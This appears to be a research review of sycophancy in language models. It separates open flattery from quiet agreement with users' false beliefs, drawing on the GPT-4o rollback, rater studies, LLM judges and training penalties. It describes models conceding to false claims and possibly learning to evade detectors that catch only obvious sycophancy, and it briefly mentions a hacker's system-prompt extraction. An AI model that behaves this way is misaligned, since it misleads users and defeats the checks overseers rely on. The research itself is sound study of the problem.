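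The result itself is also in doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code for *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that the reward models scored answers without seeing the text the questions were about. The model in training saw only the opening of each text, and GPT-4o estimated that 86% to 88% of these extracts were too short to settle the question. A model trained this way can't learn to answer correctly, and a reward model that can't check the facts can only reward arguments that sound good.

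Chandna and colleagues repeated the version based on Chatbot Arena votes, but used a newer Llama model and the full texts, and made smaller changes such as having the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas Wen and colleagues' model had stayed at about 50%. When Chandna and colleagues kept the newer model but cut the texts short again and hid them from the reward model, accuracy barely improved, though it no longer fell as the reward rose.

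These corrections weaken the claim that standard RLHF teaches models to mislead people, but they do less damage to the narrower idea that matters for quiet concession. Training favoured the truth when the reward model had access to the text, but taught the model little about which answer was right when it did not. A hurried annotator who knows no physics is closer to the reward model without the text when judging the reply about church windows. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but doubt that these experiments show how large the effect is. They did not repeat the study with human evaluators or retrain the programming model.

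## How does the answer change with who is rating?

When Chandna and colleagues hid the source texts from the reward model, training barely improved the answers. Human raters also differ in what they can check. The user who asked about the church windows believes that glass flows, reads a single reply while preparing a talk, and may click a thumbs-up button. A paid annotator uses written guidelines to compare two replies to a stranger's message and has many more comparisons to finish. A conservator of stained glass already knows the answer. An LLM judge can probably produce the right answer too, and fatigue doesn't affect it, but it mostly checks for what its instructions mention.

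In the additive model from earlier, these raters differ in *d*, the chance of noticing the error. They also differ in *h*, the lift from a compliment, because the compliment is addressed only to the user. "You clearly have a scientist's eye" may please the person preparing the talk, but an annotator has no reason to be pleased by it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. Within days, it published its first explanation of what went wrong, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. It said it had wanted the model's default personality to feel more intuitive, but had "focused too much on short-term feedback", and the replies became "overly supportive but disingenuous".

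OpenAI's longer account of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. The update changed how OpenAI used feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

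An invented example shows how a change in weights could do this. Suppose the main signal scores an effusive reply 0.3 below a plain one, while users' clicks score it 0.5 above. If clicks supply a fifth of the total reward, the effusive reply scores 0.14 lower overall, and a training pressure of 5 halves its frequency relative to the plain reply. If clicks supply two-fifths and both signals' scores stay the same, the effusive reply scores 0.02 higher overall, and training makes it slightly more common relative to the plain reply.

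Before the launch, OpenAI's offline tests, which score a model on prepared prompts, generally looked good. The company also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and looking at their clicks, side-by-side choices and usage. These users seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some of the expert testers, who spend time with each model to judge how it behaves, said this one felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because of the users' response, and later said that decision was "the wrong call".

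*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that OpenAI tested several candidate versions on users. Users preferred the replies of the winning version, known internally as HH, and were most likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH validated people in over-the-top language and tried too hard to keep them talking.

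The accounts differ on whether these experts identified the problem. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, partly because some were more worried about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the tone team had set up a discussion channel about sycophancy before the launch. In both accounts, the experts were reacting at least partly to how the model spoke.

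Users immediately complained that ChatGPT was giving them unearned praise and calling them geniuses. It told one user, who had asked as a joke, that a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

### Why this is the main counterexample

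According to the quiet-concession hypothesis, raters mark down gushing agreement. OpenAI's users apparently rewarded it. Their clicks helped to train the model, and their behaviour in the A/B test then helped to choose it from the candidates. That second step resembles best-of-N selection applied to whole models instead of single replies. A defender of the hypothesis has to explain why selecting for approval at both steps produced open flattery.

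One possible explanation is that the hypothesis applies to annotators but not to users, who were receiving the compliments themselves. The older finding that bystanders detect insincerity better than its targets supports this explanation. But it would greatly limit the hypothesis, since we should then expect open flattery whenever developers train on their own users' clicks.

The episode is weaker evidence about which style training favours more. OpenAI changed several things at once and has not published a test of the click signal on its own. It also described the update as validating doubts, fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive actions, so unwarranted agreement probably increased along with praise. Nobody has published how often each occurred before and after the update. Public complaints can't substitute for those rates, because people complain about what they notice. Few users would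 have posted a screenshot if the same update had made ChatGPT more likely to agree, in a dry tone, with the false claim that glass flows.

OpenAI restored a version from late March, known internally as GG. After the episode Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included GG. GG had been in use for about a month without a similar outcry, and it became the default again for hundreds of millions of people. This fits the idea that users tolerate sycophancy until it becomes blatant. It doesn't show that GG's sycophancy was quiet, because GG may simply have flattered people less.

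### Do users notice with time?

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would revise how it uses feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That would reduce sycophancy only if people came to dislike it. The public anger that followed the successful test may not show this happening, because the people who complained were not necessarily those who had taken part in the test. Test participants had been returning more often, which does not suggest growing irritation.

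The best evidence so far suggests that people's approval of agreement lasts. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one or none. Over three weeks, people with a chatbot had 12 conversations about questionable choices, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Compared with the neutral group, people with the sycophantic chatbot consistently found it more helpful and felt better after talking to it. They also felt more understood at the start, and that feeling grew faster.

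These participants had noticed the agreement. At the end, they rated how much their chatbot had validated and challenged them, and their ratings matched how the three versions were meant to behave. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to call its advice objective.

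This comes close to a long-term test of agreement alone, because all three chatbots had the same instructions on tone. But the researchers used a second step to remove validating language from the neutral chatbot's replies, so the sycophantic chatbot probably paid more compliments.

The appeal of a warm chatbot can fade with repeated use. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues altered a Llama model's internal activity to make it more or less "relationship-seeking", a trait that combined humour, simulated emotion and personal interest in the user. About 2,000 British adults talked to one version every weekday for four weeks. On a 100-point scale, they rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. The gap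 narrowed because people tired of the warm versions and grew to like the cold ones, at roughly the same speed. They found both about equally helpful throughout.

Kirk and colleagues conclude that short-term preferences, which developers usually train on, overestimate how much people will like this behaviour later. If both results hold more widely, long-term ratings would remove much of the reward for warmth but leave the reward for agreement, so OpenAI's remedy could push a model towards quiet concession. This inference is tentative because the two trials used different models, topics and questions, and because warmth is not the same as praise.

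People may also learn from experience to allow for a chatbot's bias without rating it lower. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, asked 1,500 people to make decisions, such as how to invest or share money. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot. The standard chatbot gave more arguments for the user's side than against it, but talking to it still brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together. The gap narrowed by 0.26 standard deviations among people who used AI at least weekly and by 0.10 among the rest. One explanation is that regular users expect some bias and discount it.

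A second chatbot, instructed to be more sycophantic, did not narrow the gap significantly for either group. Any skill that regular users had acquired apparently didn't extend to an unusually sycophantic chatbot. Participants found this chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the standard one, so users do sometimes penalize excessive sycophancy. But it was both more flattering and more agreeable, and the ratings can't show which put people off. Weekly users also gave the chatbots higher ratings than other participants did. People who like AI presumably use it more, but the result still counts against the hope that experienced users will mark sycophancy down.

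### Rating replies to your own question

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why a rater might reward agreement with a false belief. The rater may think the agreeable reply is kinder or more supportive, even without sharing the belief. Or the rater may hold the same belief and choose the reply that matches it, which Shapira and colleagues call self-agreement. Someone who sincerely asserts a false claim in a prompt believes it, but an independent rater may not. They therefore conjecture, but did not test, that training on people's ratings of replies to their own prompts produces more sycophantic models than training on independent ratings.

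How much independent raters help should depend on how common the mistake is. Let *q* be the share of independent raters who believe the claim, *s* the chance that a believer picks the concession, and *t* the chance that anyone else does. Concession then wins with probability

$$P=qs+(1-q)t$$

whereas among people who wrote the claim themselves it wins with probability *s*. Suppose *s* is 70% and *t* is 30%. If 30% of independent raters believe the claim, concession wins only 42% of comparisons, and the log-odds fall from +0.85 to −0.32. If 80% believe it, concession wins 62%, and the log-odds are still +0.49. (The numbers are invented, and the calculation is not in the paper.) Independent rating would therefore work well for an unusual misunderstanding but less well for a popular myth, such as the one about church windows.

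The conjecture concerns agreement and does not predict which tone raters will prefer. In the additive model, a rater who shares the mistake notices no error in either concession, so only the compliment can make the ratings differ. If people enjoy compliments addressed to them, ratings of replies to their own prompts should favour the concession with praise. OpenAI's thumbs-up data came from people rating replies to their own messages, and flattery followed. Linking the conjecture to that episode is an interpretation, since OpenAI did not mention self-agreement in its explanation and the conjecture was not meant to explain the episode.

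The same conjecture can extend to other ways of collecting ratings. Visitors to Chatbot Arena vote on replies to questions they typed themselves, while a contractor who receives a ready-made prompt is an independent rater. An annotator who writes a prompt for the job falls in between, since they may not believe what they wrote. Even a Chatbot Arena visitor may type a false claim only to see whether the models catch it. Preference for agreement was stronger in Chatbot Arena than in Community Alignment, as the conjecture would predict, but the datasets differ in too many other ways for this to be a test. A proper test would ask the person who wrote each prompt and a stranger what they believe about the claim, then have both rate the same pair of replies.

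### Mistakes that many raters share

Raters who work independently can still make the same errors. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose a way to look for errors caused by annotators' working conditions. Contractors often employ many annotators under the same schedules and rules, and some read distressing material. If strain changes what people prefer, it could shift many ratings in the same direction.

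If a share *f* of the ratings comes from people under strain, and strain makes them more likely to choose a certain kind of reply by δ, the overall preference for that kind of reply rises by *f*δ. With a fifth of ratings affected and a δ of 15 percentage points, a 50% preference becomes 53%, and the reward difference rises from 0 to about 0.12. A training pressure of 5 would then multiply the odds of the model giving that kind of reply by about 1.8. Collecting more ratings under the same conditions would not remove the shift.

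Shared conditions can also make a dataset less informative than it looks. If raters work in groups of *n*, and the correlation between ratings within a group is ρ, the number of ratings has to be divided by

$$1+(n-1)\rho$$

to give the equivalent number of independent ones. With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent raters.

Developers often check the quality of ratings by measuring how well annotators agree, but this does not detect errors the annotators share. If 80% of raters choose the neutral-toned concession because they believe the myth, two raters picked at random will make the same choice 68% of the time, the same rate as if 80% had chosen the correction. Testing the reward model on ratings kept out of training has the same weakness if those ratings come from the same people.

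Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have no data yet. They chose the share of strained ratings, the 15-point change, the group size and the correlation of 0.1 as illustrations. Most of the evidence they cite on strain comes from content moderators, who remove abusive material, and there is little on people who compare chatbot replies. Their planned pilot would measure the emotional style of three versions of Tülu 3. It could show whether their measures work, but not whether working conditions caused the style. Testing whether annotators' preferences change as they see more distressing content would require records that only companies hold.

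They also predict a shift towards immediate comfort and unconditional validation, which is closer to open warmth than to quiet concession. Time pressure shared by annotators might be more relevant to quiet concession. A quota that leaves no time to look up a claim would make every annotator miss the same errors, whatever the answer's tone. Wen and colleagues' evaluators had three minutes for each answer and often accepted wrong ones.

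### What LLM judges overlook

An LLM judge doesn't get tired, but it may notice a compliment more easily than a missing correction, because only the compliment appears in the text. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested this kind of difference with medical notes that an AI writes from a recorded consultation. They made 500 pairs of notes that differed in one error and checked how often a judge, which also had the transcript, scored the flawed note lower. Guessing would give a rate of 0.5. Across eight designs of judge, the rate was 0.79 to 0.94 for errors that added or altered something, but only 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions.

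*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), a study of how well models review lists of acceptable answers, found a similar gap. A model with 7 billion parameters caught 71% of the wrong answers the researchers had planted but only 10% of the right ones they had deleted. A model ten times larger caught 86% and 38%, partly by suggesting many additions that didn't belong.

Human experts may not share this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite a separate study in which physicians reviewing notes with planted errors caught omissions about as often as factual mistakes. A conservator might likewise notice if a reply helped with the talk but never mentioned that glass is a solid. OpenAI's expert testers specialized in how a model behaves, so they had no particular advantage in catching a factual mistake about windows.

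These findings are analogies, since none of the tests involved flattery or a user's false belief. They also apply to only some quiet concessions. In the neutral-toned concession about the windows, the model answers "Yes" and states that glass flows, so a judge that knows some physics could spot the false statement. A judge is more likely to miss the implicit version, in which the model drafts a line for the talk without correcting the premise. If the other reply in a preference pair includes the correction, the judge may notice more easily that this one doesn't.

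Judges do fairly well when asked a specific question about which side a reply takes. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), GPT-4o judged whether replies suggested that the user had done something wrong, and it matched the majority of three human annotators 81.5% of the time. The annotators matched each other 75.2% of the time. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) reports similarly good agreement on a reply's stance (kappa above 0.75) after the researchers wrote detailed instructions. Vaguer traits are harder to judge. When people and LLM judges rated the same 300 replies for *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), the human and LLM scores for deference correlated at only .14, the lowest of the five traits.

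More specific questions also helped with omissions. Fox and colleagues gained little from rewording the judge's instructions or combining several votes. Detection improved when the judge first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked whether each was in the note. Their two versions of this method still found only 25% and 37% of the notes with omissions, with false alarms on 3% and 6% of sound notes. For the church windows, the equivalent would be to ask whether the reply says that glass does not flow. *Sweet Talkers* (2026), a study of relationship advice, uses broader instructions. The judge must decide whether the advice accepts the speaker's assumptions or challenges them, and must work out which assumption matters.

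Using two judges helps only if they miss different errors. In *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) tested AI tutors with students who insist on a misconception, and they warn that giving in politely can look like good teaching. They report disagreement between two LLM judges as a sign that a verdict is unreliable. But two judges will agree if they both overlook a missing correction, just as annotators do when they all believe the same myth.

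An LLM judge with no instruction about praise may favour flattery even when it could easily identify it. Language models ranked Yu and Rau's five levels of validation much as people did, but the general-purpose judges that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested usually chose the more agreeable reply.

The table shows the most likely pattern for each rater, though several entries about tone are inferences. "Catch" means noticing a fault and marking it down.

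| Rater | Likely to catch | Likely to pass | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| User rating replies to their own prompt | Flattery so extreme that it becomes conspicuous | Agreement in either tone, and moderate praise | Moderate for agreement, from controlled experiments; weaker for praise, because OpenAI changed several things at once |
| Paid annotator | Errors on familiar subjects, and perhaps compliments meant for someone else | Errors that take time or knowledge to check, in either tone | Moderate for missed errors; weak for tone; no data on working conditions |
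| Expert on the subject | False claims and missing corrections | Praise attached to a correct answer | Weak: a study of physicians supports the first entry, and the second is a guess |
| Expert on how models behave | Gushing language | Plainly worded errors outside their own field | Weak: one episode, with conflicting accounts |
| LLM judge | Praise and openly stated agreement, if its instructions ask about them | Missing corrections and unchallenged premises | Moderate, but the evidence on omissions comes from other tasks |

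## Does correcting flattery leave quiet concession behind?

OpenAI's first correction to GPT-4o was a new set of standing instructions. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the text from before and after the change, and Goldman's *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (2025) quotes both versions. The old version told the model to match the user's "vibe", while the new one asked it to be warm, honest and direct, and to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". If Pliny's text is genuine, the new instructions warned explicitly against flattery but addressed false agreement only by asking for honesty.

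Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Goldman that a developer who tells a model not to be sycophantic may end up teaching it "don't be sycophantic when it'll be obvious". His reason was that it is extremely hard to give a model exactly the values its developer wants. The article reports no test of this prediction, and Adler did not claim that GPT-4o had begun to hide its sycophancy.

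Correcting flattery could leave quiet concession behind in two ways. It could remove the compliments without changing how often the model agrees with false claims, or it could cause substitution, making quiet concession more common as flattery becomes rarer. Someone who counted only compliments would see an improvement in either case.

### Changing one style without the other

Neither outcome is possible if praise and agreement always rise and fall together. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer and colleagues tested whether they do by looking for both behaviours in the internal activity of open models. They wrote replies to simple sums and factual questions, varying praise separately from whether the user was right. Like Fein and colleagues, they represented each behaviour by a direction, the difference in average activity between replies with and without it. They did this at each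 layer, or stage of processing. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, agreeing with a user who was right and agreeing with one who was wrong had almost the same direction (cosine about 0.99). The cosine fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, then rose again in later layers. The direction for praise stayed nearly at right angles to both, with a cosine below 0.2 throughout.

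A model could still use two separate directions together when it writes. To test this, the researchers added a multiple of each direction to the model's activity while it was replying and counted how often each behaviour appeared. The table gives the average change across layers, in percentage points. The last column gives the largest change in any other behaviour, including agreement with users who were right.

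| Model | Direction added | Change in that behaviour | Largest change in another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Agreement with a wrong user | 16.6 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | Agreement with a wrong user | 10.4 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | Praise | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Agreement with a wrong user | 7.1 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 |

Praise and agreement separate very well in the Qwen models and less completely in Llama, where a large change in praise also shifted agreement by about eight points.

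These interventions made the models more sycophantic, whereas a correction has to make them less so. Vennemeyer and colleagues kept only questions the models could answer, and the models almost never accepted a wrong answer to those, so there was almost no concession to remove. On a harder test of common misconceptions, Qwen3-30B agreed with the user's misinformation in 49.8% of its replies, and adding the praise direction had no measurable effect on agreement. This suggests that correcting only praise would leave quiet concession roughly unchanged, and it gives no reason to expect concession to rise.

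Other researchers have used the same kind of method to reduce "sycophancy" as a whole. Vennemeyer and colleagues explain that if the examples mix agreement with praise, the resulting direction overlaps with both, so applying it shifts both. The behaviours a correction removes therefore depend on the examples used to derive it.

### When the examples are mostly flattery

In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026) built examples with different degrees of sycophancy, using prompts in which users describe themselves and then ask an opinion question. A Llama model wrote an ordinary answer (level 0), rewrote it three times to be progressively more sycophantic, and then rewrote the ordinary answer three times in the opposite direction. An LLM judge scored the replies to 25 prompts from 0 to 4 on several attributes.

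| Level | Overt flattery | Belief conformity | Failure to correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 (least sycophantic) | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| −2 | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.00 |
| −1 | 0.08 | 0.68 | 0.16 |
| 0 (ordinary answer) | 1.20 | 1.56 | 0.16 |
| +1 | 4.00 | 1.68 | 0.32 |
| +2 | 4.00 | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| +3 (most sycophantic) | 4.00 | 0.96 | 0.00 |

Flattery rose by 0.85 points per level on average, and belief conformity by only 0.15. The most sycophantic rewrites conformed less to the user's beliefs than the ordinary answers. They expressed worship instead, with some addressing the user as a supreme being and others describing bowing to the floor.

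The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's activity into thousands of components, each ideally representing one concept. They kept the components whose average activity never fell as replies moved, level by level, away from the ordinary answer in either direction. A simple classifier using only these components labelled replies as sycophantic, neutral or rejecting with 98.3% accuracy.

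That accuracy is weak evidence that the method can detect quiet concession. The combined activity of the chosen components had a correlation of 0.75 with flattery but only 0.03 with belief conformity and 0.03 with failure to correct. Randomly chosen components did no worse on those two. A detector like this would probably miss the neutral-toned concession about the church windows, which contains nothing like the praise the detector learned from. The prompts partly explain the low correlations, because opinion questions rarely contain an error to correct.

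When Bohacek and colleagues switched off the components that rose with sycophancy, the model scored 0.33 on a measure from the ELEPHANT benchmark, compared with 0.43 under an older steering method. Because the measure combines validation, indirectness and accepted framing, a model could lower its score by validating users less while still accepting every false premise.

The top half of the table is more encouraging. It amounts to a small before-and-after test of asking a model to be less sycophantic. The first rewrite cut the flattery score by 93% and belief conformity by 56%. By the third, flattery had disappeared and conformity was down 79%. Flattery fell faster, as Adler's warning might suggest, but conformity fell too, with no sign that it was replacing flattery. Some of the remaining conformity may have been reasonable, since people can agree about politics without being sycophantic.

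### Penalizing what a detector can find

Developers can also build a correction into training by subtracting a penalty from the reward:

$$r_{\text{corrected}}(x,y)=r(x,y)-\lambda\,A(x,y)$$

Here *A* is 1 if a detector flags the reply and 0 otherwise, and λ is the size of the penalty. Shapira and colleagues work out the smallest penalty on agreement that stops training from making concession more common:

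$$\lambda^{\star}(x)=\max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

As before, $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average weights of conceding and correcting replies, and β is the training pressure. If conceding replies have no advantage, the penalty is zero. Otherwise, the penalty cancels their advantage exactly and returns the rate of concession to its level before training. Of all models that meet this condition, the resulting model is the closest to what ordinary training would have produced.

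The penalty applies only when the user is wrong, so the developer needs to know which claims are false. Fein and colleagues tried to delete agreement from reward models without this filter, and removed useful agreement along with the harmful kind. Because a separate λ for every prompt would be impractical, Shapira and colleagues also derive a single value that holds concession steady on average. They have not trained a model with either version, but they point to a 2024 experiment in which Henry Papadatos and Rachel Freedman detected agreement using a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activity. Subtracting the probe's signal from the reward reduced sycophancy in best-of-N selection.

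The four replies about the windows show why the choice of detector matters. In the earlier invented example, raters enjoy compliments in every reply, and the scores are 0 for the plain correction, 0.2 for the correction with praise, 0.1 for the neutral-toned concession and 0.3 for the concession with praise. At a pressure of 5, the smallest penalty on agreement that brings concessions back from 56.5% of replies to their original 40% is about 0.13. But this penalty doesn't penalise compliments, so 64% of replies still contain one, up from 40% before training.

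The next table shows the effect of a larger penalty, 0.4, on whatever the detector flags.

| Penalty | Plain correction | Correction with praise | Neutral-toned concession | Concession with praise | All concessions | All compliments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.4% | 25.1% | 15.2% | 41.3% | 56.5% | 66.4% |
| On praise only | 43.3% | 8.0% | 35.7% | 13.1% | 48.8% | 21.1% |
| On concession only | 36.0% | 49.0% | 4.0% | 10.9% | 15.0% | 59.9% |
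| On both | 74.8% | 13.8% | 8.3% | 3.1% | 11.4% | 16.8% |

If the detector recognises praise but not concession, compliments fall by more than two-thirds and the correction appears to work. But the model still concedes almost half the time. Neutral-toned concessions more than double because the penalty lowers the scores of flattering replies while the scores of neutral-toned concessions stay the same.

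A penalty on praise can even make a model less truthful overall. As the penalty grows, compliments disappear and the rate of concession approaches the rate among replies without praise. In this example that rate is 45%, lower than the original 56.5%. But if raters penalize gushing agreement, as in an earlier version of the example, most compliments accompany corrections and the model concedes only 30% of the time. Removing every compliment then removes those friendly corrections and raises concession to 45%. This would be substitution, although the model would not have learned to hide anything.

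A developer could check for this danger before applying the penalty by comparing how often the model concedes in replies with and without praise. If the replies without praise concede more often, the penalty could raise total concession. This test assumes that training changes only how often the model gives each kind of reply, but in a real model, learning a different tone may also change the substance of its replies. Ibrahim and colleagues made models less accurate by training them to be warm, so training a model to be less effusive might also make it concede less.

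Concession is harder to detect directly than praise. Shapira and colleagues warn that models often convey a stance implicitly or through selective framing, which makes neutrality hard to tell from soft endorsement. Training against an imperfect detector can then favour the concessions it misses. Suppose half of the neutral-toned concessions open with "Yes" and the other half only draft a sentence for the talk saying that the glass has flowed. If the detector catches only the open ones, a penalty of 0.4 at a pressure of 5 leaves about seven implied concessions for every open one. That would be Adler's prediction in practice, with "obvious" meaning whatever the detector catches.

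A student's course project offers a hint of this problem, but the effects were small and it tested only one model. The student trained the model on two-option questions in which the user always backed the wrong answer, and subtracted an LLM judge's rating of deference from the reward. Over two runs, the judge's rating fell by about 4 and 7 points out of 100, while a measure of sycophancy based on the model's internal activity rose slightly. However, the model also chose the right answer 5 and 8 percentage points more often, so it was not simply disguising its concessions. The two measures gave conflicting results on the same text, and the student could not determine which was right.

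### How often do recent models do each?

In *Sycophantic Praise*, Vennemeyer and colleagues used their measure of excess praise to build a benchmark called SyPr. It contains 13,200 combinations of a user, a contribution and a prompt. The users range from children to professors, and their contributions include solutions to mathematics problems, moral arguments and meaningless sentences written to sound profound.

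| Model | Replies with excess praise |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1% |
| Qwen3 30B | 29.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 32.3% |

The overall figure for GPT-5.4 may be wrong. Half of the prompts end with "What do you think?", and every other model's overall rate is the average of its rates with and without that question. GPT-5.4's rates are 15.2% with the question and 7.1% without it, which would average about 11%. When two of the researchers judged 1,000 replies from GPT-5.4 and Claude by hand, they found excess praise in 17.0% of GPT-5.4's replies and 18.6% of Claude's. The difference between the two models is therefore too uncertain to rank them.

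The difference between subjects is much larger. Claude praised users too much in 0.3% of replies about chemistry and 1.3% about economics, but 41.9% about moral reasoning. GPT-5.4's rate on moral reasoning was 53.9%. Auditors who used only factual questions, such as the one about church windows, could conclude that a model had stopped flattering people when it still did so on other subjects.

The models' praise also depended little on what people had contributed. GPT-5.4 users deserved almost 200 times as much praise in the most deserving tenth of interactions as in the least deserving tenth, but they received only about four times as much (1.87 compared with 0.43). A penalty on all praise would therefore make the model less encouraging to people who had done well, without teaching it to tell them apart from people who had not.

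Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured the other fault by giving 14 models 3,298 messages that invited agreement and counting how often they agreed inappropriately. The rate ranged from 0.18%, or about six replies, to 47.88%. The measure includes omissions and implied validation, so a model could not score well just by avoiding explicit agreement. The average rate was 34.2% when the user seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% when the user welcomed it.

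The range shows that modern training doesn't inevitably produce quiet concession. It can't show whether the models with low rates also avoid flattery, because the measure doesn't count supportive language. Claude Sonnet 4.6 appeared in both tests, but GPT-5.4 did not, and the closest OpenAI model in the second test was GPT-5.2. Developers have released newer models since these tests.

### Why separate benchmarks cannot show substitution

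Substitution is a change over time, so a study must measure both styles before and after a correction to detect it. SyPr and the test of 14 models each measured one style once. A model that now overpraises in 12% of replies and concedes in 5% may have had the same rates a year earlier, or higher rates of both. This would be substitution only if the model had started with more praise and less concession.

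Comparing many models does not solve the problem. If the models that praise least also concede most, the cause could be substitution, or it could be differences in companies' training data or in the faults they care about.

Even for one model at one time, separate rates of praise and concession aren't enough to calculate how often it concedes quietly, without praise. Suppose a model praises in 12% of its replies to false claims and concedes in 20%. Quiet concessions could make up anywhere from 8% of replies, if every reply with praise also concedes, to 20%, if none does. The two benchmarks also use different prompts, so even this range would not apply to their results.

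A single score for sycophancy can also hide a shift from flattery to concession. Keough (2026), in *The Granularity Gap*, compared three generations of Google's Gemini models on 350 adversarial prompts, using a scale from 1 to 5. Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 1.43 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview 1.42, with worse scores for the generation in between. The nearly equal averages could mean that nothing had changed, or that a fall in flattery had offset a rise in concession. Keough also found that sycophantic replies tended to be less truthful, and that this link became stronger in later generations. A shift from flattery to concession would produce that pattern, but so would other changes, because some prompts were requests for help with harmful acts and had little to do with either style.

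Conlon and Schwardmann come closer to measuring change over time. They sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies and found no trend towards greater sycophancy in newer models. In their main experiment, they scored flattery, agreeableness and the balance of arguments separately. Comparing successive models from each company on all three scores could show whether flattery fell while one-sided support held steady. But the messages concern decisions such as how to invest, and the users state a leaning rather than a false belief, so a model that favours the user's side may be giving poor advice without accepting a false claim.

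The existing data would support a better test. In SyPr's mathematics, chemistry and economics questions, half of the users' answers are wrong. Someone could reread the replies to the wrong answers and record whether each accepts the mistake, which would give all four combinations of stance and tone for the same prompts. Repeating this with an earlier and a later version of one model would show what changed.

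Identifying the cause would take a training experiment. One copy of a model would receive a penalty on praise, another a penalty on concession, a third both, and a fourth neither. People who knew the right answers would then grade all four. The researchers would need about 900 false claims to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in quiet concession from 15% to 20% between two copies.

### Can a model have little of both?

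In theory, a developer can reduce both flattery and quiet concession. In the invented example, when both are penalized, the model corrects the user in 89% of replies, mostly without compliments. General instructions also seem to move both styles in the same direction. The more sycophantic chatbot that Conlon and Schwardmann tested was more flattering and more agreeable than the standard one on all 30 of their decision tasks. When the request was for less sycophancy, the rewrites by Bohacek and colleagues reduced both.

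Some evidence from real use supports this. The programmer Simon Willison quotes a 2026 article by Anthropic on conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. An automatic classifier checked whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, gave praise in proportion to merit and spoke frankly. It found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of conversations. This combined rate can't show whether quiet concession replaced flattery, but if the classifier counted every conversation that contained either one, neither could have appeared in more than 9%.

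That limit depends on the classifier's accuracy, and LLM judges tend to overlook missing corrections. The rate was also much higher on some subjects, at 38% for spirituality and 25% for relationships. People often want support on these subjects, and there is no agreed answer to check against, much like the moral questions on which SyPr found the most excess praise.

Claude models also had some of the lowest rates of inappropriate agreement in the test by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a 41.9% rate of excess praise on moral reasoning. Together, these results hint that Claude models rarely concede but still flatter, the reverse of Adler's worry. The comparison is loose because the two tests used different prompts and covered different Claude models.

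A low rate of inappropriate agreement in a test may also rise in ordinary use. Bhattacharjee and colleagues repeated their test with a short profile of the user placed before each message, as a chatbot with a memory might do. Inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models, by 7 percentage points on average. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The researchers did not record whether the additional agreement came with praise.
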